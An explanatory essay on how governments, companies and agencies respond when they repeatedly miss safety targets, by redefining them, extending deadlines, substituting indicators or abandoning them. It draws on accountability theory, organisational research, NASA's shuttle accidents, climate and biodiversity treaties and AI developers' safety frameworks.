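# How Institutions Respond When Their Safety Targets Keep Being Missed

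## Safety targets, repeated misses and accountability

A safety target is a level of protection or harm reduction that an institution says it will reach, usually by a stated date. Governments set such targets for greenhouse gas emissions, species survival and the spread of disease. Railways set them for accidents, and states with chemical weapons have set them for destroying their stocks. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published similar commitments about the dangers of their models.

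Institutions miss many of these targets, and some miss the same one repeatedly. An institution that keeps missing a target can improve its performance, or it can leave its performance unchanged and either revise the target's date, measure or required level, or stop mentioning the target. Changing a target is sometimes justified, because people often set targets with little information and later learn that they chose the wrong ones. But a change can also hide a failure while leaving the people at risk no safer. To tell which has happened, an outsider has to know exactly which part of the target changed and who had the standing to object.

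### The parts of a target

A hypothetical railway company has several hundred level crossings, where about nine people die each year. It promises that from 2030 no more than five people a year will die there, and it agrees to pay the safety regulator a fine for each year it misses this target.

That promise has six parts. The *indicator*, or measure of success, is deaths per year. The *required level* is five or fewer, and the *deadline* is 2030. The *scope* is every death on any crossing in the network. The *responsible party* is the company, and the *consequence of failure* is the fine.

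The target's indicator, level, deadline and scope together determine whether the company has met it. Let D(S, t) be the number of deaths in year t within scope S. The company succeeds if D(S, t) ≤ L in every year t from T onwards, where L is the required level and T the deadline. Suppose nine people die in 2030, as in most earlier years, so the company has missed its target. The table shows what happens to that result if the company changes one part of the target and leaves the other five alone.

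| Part changed | New version | Result for the same nine deaths | Name of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most five deaths a year from 2030 | Missed | |
| Required level | At most ten deaths a year | Met | Redefinition |
| Scope | Trespassers, four of the nine, no longer count | Met | Redefinition |
| Deadline | At most five deaths a year from 2035 | Not yet due | Deadline extension |
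| Indicator | At least 90% of crossings have automatic barriers (92% do) | Met | Indicator substitution |
| Responsible party | Local road authorities answer for the deaths | Missed, but not by the company | |
| Consequence | A letter from the regulator replaces the fine | Missed, at no cost | |

*Redefinition* here means keeping a target's name while changing the level or scope required to meet it. *Deadline extension* means moving a target's date without changing its content. *Indicator substitution* means judging progress by a different measure from the one in the original target.

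Adopting a new indicator could also be called redefinition, since it changes what counts as success, but it deserves a separate name because outsiders find it harder to check the results against the original target. If a company changes its target of five deaths, readers who know that nine people died can still compare nine with five, but they can't work out the number of deaths if they know only that 92% of crossings have barriers.

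When an institution changes who is responsible for a target or the consequence of missing it, the target has still been missed, but accountability for the miss changes. Governments argued over such a change in October 2026, at a conference in Yerevan of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the United Nations treaty on protecting nature. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that developed countries had failed to keep their promise to raise at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Some major economies pushed at the conference for a longer list of countries that should pay. The compromise allows a country that wants to join the donors to "signal interest" in confidential consultations before the next conference, in 2028. A longer list might well raise more money, but it would also make it harder to say who had fallen short.

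An institution can also drop all six parts at once. In *quiet abandonment*, it stops pursuing the target, or stops reporting on it, without saying so. For example, the railway's safety report for 2031 has no page on level crossings. In *open withdrawal*, the institution announces that the target no longer holds and gives its reasons. Both end the target, but after an open withdrawal outsiders know it has ended and can dispute the reasons.

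Real institutions often combine these responses, for instance by moving a date and adding a new indicator in the same document. The names describe what changed, not whether the change was right. Lowering the railway's limit from five deaths to three would also be a redefinition.

### One miss, many misses, and promises that cannot be missed

A single miss is weak evidence that an institution is failing. Suppose the railway brings its average down to five deaths a year. If the deaths occur independently of one another, it will still record six or more in about 38% of years by chance. The probability of six or more in each of three consecutive years is about 6%, and for five consecutive years it is less than 1%. Punishing the first miss would therefore often mean punishing bad luck, but a regulator that ignores five in a row is almost certainly overlooking a real failure.

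A *chronic miss* is a failure to meet the same target, or its successors, over several periods. The definition includes successors because otherwise an institution could reset the count by writing a new target whenever an old one expired. In 2022, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted their present targets, for 2030, after missing the Aichi targets, which they had agreed in 2010 for 2020. Someone who counts from 2010 will see the present targets as a second attempt, while someone who counts from 2022 will see a programme in its early years.

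What counts as a miss also depends on whether the target is an outcome, such as the railway's limit on deaths, or an action, such as fitting barriers at 200 crossings. The company controls its building programme far more closely than it controls drivers' behaviour, so it has fewer excuses for late barriers than for exceeding the limit on deaths. But deaths can still rise even if it fits barriers at all 200 crossings.

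International lawyers draw a related distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. The International Court of Justice relied on it in a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states owe each other and future generations over climate change. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that under an obligation of conduct, a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to bring about the objective. An obligation of result requires a specific outcome, but that outcome can itself be an action, so the legal categories don't quite match the everyday ones. The firm's example is a duty to adopt national climate policies. A state does not fulfil this duty by adopting a policy as a formality, because the policy must be capable of achieving its goal.

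According to DevelopmentAid's (2026) account of a webinar on the opinion, carrying out a national climate plan is an obligation of conduct. A government therefore does not break the law merely by missing its own emissions target. A critic would have to show that it did not try hard enough, which takes a much longer argument than comparing its emissions with the target.

Some promises depend on a condition instead of a date. The railway might say that if more than 1,000 vehicles a day come to use any crossing, it will close that crossing until it has built a bridge. This is an *if-then commitment*. AI developers make the same kind of commitment when they promise to apply set safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a set capability. Such promises make up much of what they have published, including Anthropic's policy. The railway cannot miss its target while traffic stays below 1,000 vehicles,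 and if it raises the threshold to 1,500 when traffic reaches 950, it still has not missed it. A missed dated target usually becomes public before the target is revised, but an if-then commitment can be revised before it is ever missed. A search for missed targets will not find such a revision, so an outsider has to compare successive versions of the text.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

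Whether any of these changes matters to outsiders depends on what they can do about it. The usual word for this is "accountability". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines it as a relation between an *actor*, such as an official, an agency or a company, and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. A parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist can be a forum. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which is often general praise for being open and well run, and an observer can check whether it applies.

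The relation has three stages. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the railway's case, the company tells the regulator that nine people died and blames a late delivery of barriers. The regulator asks why the company didn't order them until 2029, finds the answer poor, and imposes the fine.

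Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last stage, in which the actor may face consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think the actor must at least risk a sanction, because that risk distinguishes accountability from providing information without commitment. The power to sanction must exist, even if the forum does not use it. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward actors, and because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still be very effective in getting a wrong put right. Consequences can also be informal. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career were ruined by bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and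 parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

On this definition, transparency does not amount to accountability, because publishing information that a forum could use does not create the forum. Bovens has a similar doubt about what he calls social accountability, where an agency answers to interest groups, customers or the public. These groups often cannot impose consequences, and it may be unclear who would ask the questions.

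In his account, accountability also comes after the fact, so an institution that controls its own target can change it between the conduct and the judgement. The regulator who meets in 2031 to consider nine deaths may find that the institution has raised the limit to ten. Unless the regulator can insist on the old limit or demand reasons for the new one, it has nothing left to judge.

### Who checks compliance

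The climate and biodiversity treaties and the AI developers' policies differ a good deal in how many of these stages they contain.

The Convention on Biological Diversity is a 1992 treaty with 196 parties. In 2022 they adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of 23 targets for 2030. The Conference of the Parties, which checks progress, is made up of the same governments that have to meet the targets.

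Suppose a government has promised to protect 30% of its land and has reached 18%. It fills in the common template for its national report, due by 28 February 2026, gives the figure for the agreed indicator, and publishes the report. That completes Bovens's informing stage, but none of the other stages has to follow. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2022), peer review of a country is voluntary, so the government takes questions only if it chooses to. The parties do review progress together, but a later decision, the Convention's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2025), confines that review to collective progress, "with no focus on individual Parties", and requires it to be "non-punitive". Under the Convention's own procedure, nobody judges the 18% and the government faces no consequences for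 it. Its own parliament, courts or newspapers may challenge it over the report, in which case they are the forum.

Even the informing stage is incomplete. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* reported that 125 parties, a little under two thirds of the total, had submitted their national reports by March 2026.

The first collective review took place at Yerevan. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the evidence before the conference showed the world is off track for the 23 targets. Governments noted "with deep concern" that they will not achieve the targets unless action is "rapidly accelerated", as quoted by Carbon Brief, and they urged countries to do more. This judgement is frank, but it holds no particular country responsible. Bovens describes the "problem of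 many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that a forum cannot work out whom to blame. A review that is not allowed to single out any country has that problem by design.

The 194 parties to the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty adopted in 2015, have agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5 °C. Each government sets its own contribution in a national climate plan, which it must renew every five years. Most governments must also report every two years on their emissions and their progress with the plan, but these reports are optional for the poorest countries and small island states. Experts review the reports, and governments then question one another in sessions that every party has to attend. The questioning runs slowly, and only 49 parties had been through it by July 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting*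 (2026), from the treaty's compliance committee.

That committee comes closest to a forum that can judge. It checks whether a government has filed a current plan and the required reports, but it cannot rule that a plan is too weak or penalise a government for missing its own target. In July 2026 it found that 45 parties had not submitted a new climate plan. By 9 November the number had fallen to 31, based on the count of submissions in the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the annual climate summit. Twelve governments that had failed to file a plan, a report or both had never replied to the committee's letters, despite several reminders. Bad publicity is about the mildest consequence on Bovens's list, but the committee's members could not agree on whether to publish the twelve names and postponed the decision until their September meeting.

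**AI safety frameworks.** A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. Under a typical clause, if a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without stronger protection against misuse and theft.

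No treaty backs these documents. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a line, and can rewrite the policy. Outside evaluators work largely by agreement with the company they are evaluating. Most close readers of a framework are researchers, journalists and campaigners, a social forum in Bovens's sense, who can ask questions but cannot compel answers. Legislators have begun to add forums with more power. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. The law still largely lets developers set their own thresholds.

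## Why organisations change the goal instead of their performance

Most of the institutions described above set their own targets, so one that misses a target can lower it instead of improving its performance. People who study companies, public agencies and NASA have found several reasons why an institution might do this. Only some of these reasons involve deliberate evasion.

### How a goal drifts towards performance

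Richard Cyert and James March gave the standard account in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that managers hold an *aspiration level*, the performance they currently treat as satisfactory, and rarely look for the best possible result because they lack the time and information to find it. Managers count anything below the aspiration level as failure, and failure makes them revise that level as well as search for a solution.

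Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write Cyert and March's rule for that revision as

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

where A is the aspiration level, P is the organisation's own performance, C is the performance of comparable organisations, and the three weights add up to one. A common simplification leaves the other organisations out:

A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

The weight *a* measures how much the organisation's new goal depends on its old one. The goal never changes if *a* is 1, and it equals last year's result if *a* is 0.

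Suppose an organisation sets a first target of 100 and performs at 60 every year. If it sets each new target by giving the previous target a weight of 0.7 and its latest performance a weight of 0.3, its second target is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Later targets are calculated in the same way.

| Year | Target | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 88 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 60 | 19.6 |
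| 4 | 73.7 | 60 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 69.6 | 60 | 9.6 |

Each revision multiplies the gap between target and performance by a constant factor a, so after t revisions the gap is aᵗ times its original size. After four revisions the gap has shrunk by three quarters although performance has not changed, and anyone who reads only the annual shortfall will see steady progress.

This organisation still misses its target every year, but it would need very little improvement in performance to start meeting it. If performance rises by one point a year, then after eight revisions it has reached 68 and the target has fallen to 67.2. The organisation now meets its target, although it has covered only a fifth of the distance to its original goal.

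The performance of comparable organisations can slow this slide or deepen it. Suppose each new target gives a weight of 0.7 to the old target, 0.2 to the organisation's own performance and 0.1 to its peers' performance. For an organisation stuck at 60, the target settles at 70 if its peers achieve 90, so it keeps missing. If they achieve only 40, the target settles at about 53, and the organisation meets it without improving. Organisations that all miss their targets together, as governments did with the Aichi biodiversity targets, therefore put little upward pressure on one another.

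Levitt and March (1988) explain in *Organizational Learning* that an organisation is more likely to repeat a routine that has been associated with meeting a target. Once the target has been lowered far enough, a routine that failed against the old target counts as a success, and managers lose their reason to look for a better one.

Experiments and field data support the general idea better than the exact formula. Lant's *Aspiration Level Adaptation* (1992) studied groups of people playing the top managers of simulated companies. A simple rule of adjusting to feedback described their goals more reliably than models that assume rational forecasting, although the groups did not always adjust in small steps. Mezias, Chen and Murphy's *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (2002) found that goals in a real company also depended on the old goal and the latest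 results. Units that trailed comparable units tended to get higher goals, which the paper attributes to managers trying to even out performance.

The formula fit less well in a test by Sinha and colleagues, which used 336 simulated battery makers run by teams of business students who set their own sales targets. The three weights added up to about 0.78 instead of one. For a given level of performance, a higher old target went with a lower new one, the opposite of what Cyert and March's rule implies. The simulation bankrupted teams that repeatedly fell short of their own targets, even by small amounts, and the researchers suspect that this made teams retreat from goals they had failed to reach. If they are right, the threat of punishment can itself pull targets down, which complicates Bovens's view that accountability requires a possible sanction. But these were two-hour classroom exercises,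 and a ministry can't go bankrupt for missing a target.

### Searching for a solution or reinterpreting the failure

In Cyert and March's account, failure is useful because it prompts managers to look for something better, but it does so less dependably than the theory suggests. In *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (2018), Verver, van Zelst and colleagues combined 259 results from 154 studies and found stronger evidence that performance feedback affects how much organisations search than that it affects how much they change. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a review of 113 studies, attributes much of the conflict between findings to differences in the kind of feedback, the kind of action and the setting.

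*Reluctant to change* (Audia and Brion, 2006) points to two industries in which poor performance did little to prompt change. Radio stations with a high audience share became much less likely to change their format, while those with a low share became only somewhat more likely to do so. Among shipbuilders, good returns discouraged managers from launching innovations, but poor returns had no effect.

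Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia argued in *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback* (2012) that poor results threaten managers' view of themselves as competent, and that managers can protect that view by reinterpreting the results. They may give more weight to a goal they did meet, describe the missed goal in vaguer terms, or compare themselves with someone who did worse. Managers can do this without lying, and those who sincerely come to see a result as acceptable will see no need to improve it.

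For example, a 2004 interviewer asked Michael Eisner, then head of Disney, why a falling share price and unhappy board members should not lead to a change of leadership, as they had in 1984. Eisner pointed to the film studio's results, the sports network, the theme parks and the cash flow, and said that the company's position had never been stronger.

Audia and Brion, who quote the interview, tested the idea on 89 undergraduates. Each student played the general manager of a radio station and received two measures of its performance, audience share and the time people spent listening. The instructions called audience share the most critical measure and said that analysts and advertisers relied less on listening time. The researchers randomly varied whether each measure had risen or fallen since 1998. They asked what percentage of the programming schedule the student would change. The table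 shows the average answers.

| | Listening time rose to 18 hours a week | Listening time fell to 2 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Audience share rose to 9% | 21% | 31% |
| Audience share fell to 1% | 38% | 56% |

When audience share had fallen, good news about listening time cut the planned changes by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. When share had risen, the difference was 10 points and not significant. Audia and Brion concluded that students paid attention to listening time, the less important measure, only when it made their performance look better.

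That conclusion sounds firmer than the numbers justify. An unbiased manager would also take some account of listening time, equally in both rows, so the conclusion depends on whether 18 points differs from 10. The standard test of that difference, the interaction test, was not significant. Audia and Brion reply that this test often fails to detect the kind of pattern they predicted.

Two other findings from the experiment support this argument. Among students who saw a poor share and good listening time, 71% gave listening time more importance than the instructions had, compared with 50% of the others. Good listening time also cut planned changes by 25 points among students who had rated themselves well above their peers in an earlier questionnaire, compared with 8 points among the rest. However, these comparisons use groups of only nine to twelve students.

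Audia and Brion then studied eight American makers of disk drives over 88 company-years. In this fast-growing industry, revenue growth mattered more than profit. When a company's growth had slowed, it launched roughly a third fewer new products if its profitability had improved than if it had worsened. This fits the idea that managers took comfort in the better measure, but a company with improving profitability may have had sound reasons to leave its products alone.

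Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) found that people in a self-enhancing frame of mind chose weaker and less similar organisations to compare themselves with. In *How Mixed Performance Feedback Shapes Exploration* (Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann, 2025), hearing about a high-performing peer generally encouraged people to try new options. But people with a strong tendency to self-enhance explored about as little as those who had heard about a low-performing peer.

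People also change their goals to protect their preferences, not only their self-image. In *Public officials' interpretation of conflicting performance information*, Lerusse and Van de Walle (2023) ran a survey experiment with 4,248 responses, in which public officials judged service providers on conflicting measures. Officials who preferred public or private provision changed which goals they treated as important so that their judgement matched their preference.

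An institution that keeps its policy after an ambiguous miss may be investigating the miss rather than denying it. *Learning from Inconsistent Performance Feedback*, which used a laboratory experiment and more than ten years of records from an online community, confirmed that people change their strategies less after mixed feedback. But they also put more effort into finding out which strategies worked, which helped improve their later results. An outsider can check by asking what the institution has done to investigate.

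How an organisation responds to missed targets depends a lot on whether anyone can contradict the person at the top. Blagoeva, Mom and colleagues (2020), in *Problem-solving or self-enhancement?*, found that companies responded to mixed feedback with less research and development when the chief executive's power came from position, ownership or expertise, and with more when it came from prestige. *Set up for a Fall*, which used surveys of American chief executives, other managers and board members from 2001 to 2007, found that flattered chief executives were slower to change strategy after poor results. This could prolong their companies' low performance, and the flattery may eventually have made the executives more likely to be dismissed.

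The timing of scrutiny may also matter. Audia and Brion suggest that people judge themselves more realistically if they know beforehand that someone will examine their decisions, and become more defensive if the scrutiny comes after a bad outcome. They did not test this, but if they are right, a forum that waits for a missed target before asking questions will get the most defensive answers. In *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, an article from Tuck School of Business, Audia also warns that "having too many goals can make corporations less accountable". With more measures, a company has more chances to find one that makes it look good.

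### Talk for one audience, action for another

Unlike the students in the radio experiment, real institutions have boards or voters to satisfy. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan built their explanation on that fact in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the plans, offices and procedures that society expects of well-run ones, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. When the formal plan conflicts with daily practice, the organisation keeps both and loosens the connection between them. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*, and it lasts more easily if nobody inspects the work closely.

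Nils Brunsson, a Swedish scholar of management, took the argument further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). He argued that organisations face conflicting demands, so they may satisfy one group with talk, another with formal decisions, and a third with action. Suppose campaigners want the railway to prevent deaths at crossings and shareholders want it to hold down spending. The company can give the campaigners a target and the shareholders a budget with no money for barriers. In Brunsson's view, an ambitious promise about 2030 makes it easier for the company to do little now.

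James Westphal and Edward Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) examined American companies that announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Some did not carry them out, and this happened more often where the chief executive had more power over the board.

If decoupling is occurring, an institution may never lower a target it misses. It can renew the target at the same level, or raise it, since much of the benefit comes from announcing it. A budget or work plan that stays the same when the target changes is the warning sign of decoupling.

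### How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle

In the space shuttle programme, engineers and managers gradually accepted more damage than the original design allowed, while still believing the shuttle was safe to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but after some flights engineers found that gas had eroded the seals. A secondary ring had stopped the gas each time, so NASA kept flying and waived its own requirements for the seals, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers also added a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle's safe returns seemed to confirm that such fixes worked, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.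 In January 1986 the seals failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

The process resembled the aspiration formula, because reviewers compared the latest damage with what earlier reviews had accepted and loosened the standard a little after each safe flight. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the pattern of evidence encouraged this. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. When damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

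Two features of NASA kept anyone from stopping the slide. The agency had to meet launch schedules to secure its annual funding from Congress, and those schedules left no time to fully study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA also had a four-tier review before every launch, but the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. They had no independent way to judge how serious the erosion was, so they ended up ratifying the engineers' conclusions. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, although nobody hid the erosion and everyone at the agency knew about it.

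The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on individual managers. Some of them then retired early or moved to other posts, and NASA tightened its procedures. NASA also set up the safety office that the commission had recommended, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the commission wanted. The safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were checking.

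In 2003 a piece of foam insulation struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and caused its destruction. NASA had recorded foam damage for years. Days after the accident the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." The pattern had returned after NASA replaced managers, which supports Vaughan's view that the cause lay in the organisation. Its return does not show which part of the organisation mattered most, since political and budget decisions had also undone some of the reforms.

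### Avoiding blame

Organisations sometimes change a target for more calculated reasons. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A politician facing blame for a loss may therefore keep the issue off the agenda, redefine it, or pass the decision to someone else.

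Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts tactics for avoiding blame into three kinds, each of which an institution can apply to a target. Presentational tactics are arguments about whether any harm occurred and who caused it. A railway uses one when it announces the share of crossings with barriers instead of the number of deaths. Agency tactics move responsibility elsewhere, for instance to local road authorities. Policy tactics shape the commitment itself so that it exposes nobody to blame, for example by making it vague or setting a deadline after the minister has left office.

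Politicians also choose measures that can earn them credit. *Elected Executives' Preferences for Performance Assessment* reports a survey experiment in which 243 Colombian mayors chose an indicator of cost, quantity or quality to assess a programme. They tended to prefer quantity, and the researchers link such preferences to opportunities for claiming credit. A mayor who reports kilometres of road instead of the road's condition may not have to report a failure.

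### Learning that the first target was wrong

All of these explanations treat the original target as the right standard, but it may have been a poor guess. Lant found that her groups tended to set optimistic goals, and that simple adjustment to feedback could, over time, produce behaviour consistent with rationality. On this view, a fall from 100 to 69.6 may reflect an organisation correcting its early optimism.

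Moving a target towards actual results is sensible if the target is a forecast of what an organisation can achieve. The aspiration formula can support this reading, because forecasters use the same equation, called exponential smoothing, to predict sales and other quantities from past figures.

But a safety target usually also expresses a judgement about how much harm people should have to accept. Nine deaths at level crossings are evidence of what the railway can achieve with its present methods and budget, but they are little help in judging whether nine deaths are tolerable or what the railway could achieve if it spent more. If the company discovers that barriers cost three times as much as it expected, or that they prevent fewer collisions, that is relevant, but whether it justifies a less ambitious target is a separate, ethical question.

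### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Several of these processes can lead to the same published change, such as a lower limit or a new measure, but they should leave different evidence in how the target moves and in the organisation's internal records.

| Explanation | How the target would change | What internal records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration drift | It follows recent results, up as well as down | Planners starting from last year's figure |
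| Self-enhancement | Emphasis moves to whichever measure looks best | Managers who sincerely rate the results as good |
| Decoupling | It stays high or rises, but spending does not follow | Staff who do not use the target in their work |
| Normalisation of deviance | Exceptions accumulate until they become the standard | Technical reviews that find each exception safe |
| Blame avoidance | It changes when someone is about to pass judgement | Discussion of voters, courts or the press |
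| Learning | It changes when new evidence arrives, in either direction | Evidence that planners lacked when they set the target |

One organisation can fit several rows. A minister may change an indicator to avoid blame, and the officials who report on it may come to believe the new one is better. Internal records are also hard to get. Vaughan could compare the two shuttle accidents in detail because each had led to an official investigation and she worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation.

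Outsiders who have only the published targets can still look at the direction of successive changes. People who revise an estimate well cannot predict which way the next revision will go, because they would already have made any change they could predict. An institution that is learning should therefore raise its target about as often as it lowers it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would all be cuts only one time in sixteen.

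The organisation whose first target was 100 fails this test. Anyone who knew its rule and saw its performance stuck at 60 could have predicted all four cuts. A run of cuts entitles outsiders to ask what the institution learned before each one, though it does not prove evasion, since several pieces of bad news can arrive in succession.

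## Redefinition: changing what counts as success

Outsiders can see that an institution has repeatedly lowered its target only if they can tell which revisions lowered it. An institution that redefines its target keeps the old name, so its new results can look comparable with its old ones when they are not. Because the old records still exist, outsiders can usually rescore them under the new definition to find out how much the change matters.

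### Redefinition, correction and the re-scoring test

If the railway raises its limit from five deaths a year to ten, it has redefined its target. Suppose instead that it finds a clerical error: two of the nine people recorded as dying on level crossings in 2030 died on a station platform. Lowering the count to seven corrects a measurement, because the limit is still five and the company still counts the same kind of death. In the earlier notation, a correction improves the estimate of D(S, t), while a redefinition changes the scope S or the required level L.

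The company might call it a correction when it stops counting trespassers, but an outsider can check whether the original wording already excluded them and whether the company has revised every year's figures or only the recent ones. If it removes trespassers from its 2030 figures but not from those for 2025, it will report a fall in deaths that never happened. Real corrections also sometimes hurt the institution that makes them. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, concluded that better data and methods had added about 0.1 °C to estimates of past warming. This moved estimated warming closer to the world's temperature limits, which stayed the same.

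The *re-scoring test* scores every past year under both the old and new definitions and counts the misses that become successes. Suppose nine, eight, eleven and seven people die on the crossings in the years 2030 to 2033. Under the old limit of five deaths a year, the railway missed its target four times. Under a new limit of ten, it missed only once, so the redefinition turns three misses into successes.

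Such a result doesn't prove that the new limit is wrong, but the company must then explain why eight deaths were a failure in 2031 and would be a success today. Outsiders should also recalculate the size of each miss under the new definition, because a redefinition can shrink a shortfall without erasing it. And they should look for past successes that would now count as failures, since a company that had merely found a better definition would often have a few.

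The test requires past results to score. None exist when a developer changes an AI capability threshold that no model has reached, and few exist when a target's date is far in the future. For distant targets, outsiders can score forecasts instead, as they can with the best-known climate target.

### Three readings of the 1.5 °C limit

Read plainly, the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit is a ceiling on warming above pre-industrial levels. The treaty does not mention *overshoot*, which the Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot* defines as temporarily exceeding the threshold and then returning below it.

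Scientists introduced the idea of overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5 °C and later falls back below it, because few of their modelled futures stayed under that limit throughout. A 2018 IPCC report grouped the most ambitious futures as having "no or limited" overshoot, where limited meant less than 0.1 °C. Governments and campaigners then used that group as the benchmark for meeting the 1.5 °C limit.

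The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares climate pledges with climate goals every year, has since abandoned that benchmark. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP expected a larger overshoot of 1.5 °C, very likely within a decade. In September 2026 it published a separate report on overshoot. According to Eos, this was the first time UNEP had called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, nevertheless told journalists that 1.5 °C "is still the goal", to be approached "from above".

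The table applies each reading to one possible future, in which warming peaks at 1.75 °C around 2050 and falls back to 1.5 °C by 2100.

| Reading of the limit | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Warming never passes 1.5 °C | Missed |
| No or limited overshoot | Warming passes 1.5 °C by less than 0.1 °C and returns by 2100 | Missed |
| Lowest possible overshoot | Warming peaks as low as is still feasible and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100 | Met |

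This is a redefinition because the target keeps its name and number while the condition for meeting it weakens. Any future that meets the first condition also meets the third, but many meet only the third. The change also adds a date to a limit that had none. Governments fail under the ceiling reading as soon as warming passes 1.5 °C, but under the return reading nobody can establish a final failure before 2100, long after the ministers now responsible have left office.

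UNEP could have dropped the 1.5 °C goal, as Scotland dropped its 2030 emissions target. That would have left governments with "well below 2 °C", which is vaguer and permits more harm. The International Court of Justice also treated 1.5 °C as the primary temperature goal in its 2025 opinion, so keeping it preserves a standard that people can invoke in court.

### How many years to average

The date when warming breaches the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit depends on the averaging period, which the agreement does not specify. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. But the UN held that only a long-term exceedance would breach the agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) put long-term warming at 1.4 °C.

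Averaging makes sense because a natural fluctuation such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can raise a single year's temperature by a tenth of a degree or more, just as chance can give the railway one bad year. A long average removes most of this noise, but it also delays the judgment of whether the target has been missed. Suppose underlying warming is 1.4 °C in 2026 and rises by 0.025 °C a year, which is close to the recent pace.

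| Rule for declaring a breach | Year of the breach | Underlying warming in that year |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year above 1.5 °C | 2024 | 1.35 °C |
| Underlying warming reaches 1.5 °C | 2030 | 1.5 °C |
| Average of the latest 20 years reaches 1.5 °C | 2040 | 1.75 °C |

Under the last rule, governments would learn that warming had crossed 1.5 °C only when it was already a quarter of a degree past it. The IPCC instead dates a crossing to the middle of a 20-year period. In this example that is about 2030, but observations alone cannot confirm it until about 2040. To avoid this delay, Richard Betts and colleagues proposed in *Approaching 1.5 °C* (2023) averaging the last ten years of observations with projections for the next ten.

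Climate scientists were using averages of 20 or 30 years well before any single year passed 1.5 °C, so the long average is not itself a redefinition. Switching now from 20 years to 30 would be a redefinition, and in this example it would postpone the breach by another five years.

### The emissions gap under two benchmarks

UNEP's *emissions gap* for a given year is the difference between what the world would emit if governments kept their pledges and what it could emit on a path that meets the temperature goal. A change to the path therefore changes the gap, even if no government changes its pledge.

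UNEP made such a change in October 2026. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of the executive summary, puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, in carbon dioxide (CO2) equivalent, when measured against the new path, compared with 25 billion against the old one. Both figures assume that governments carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign finance.

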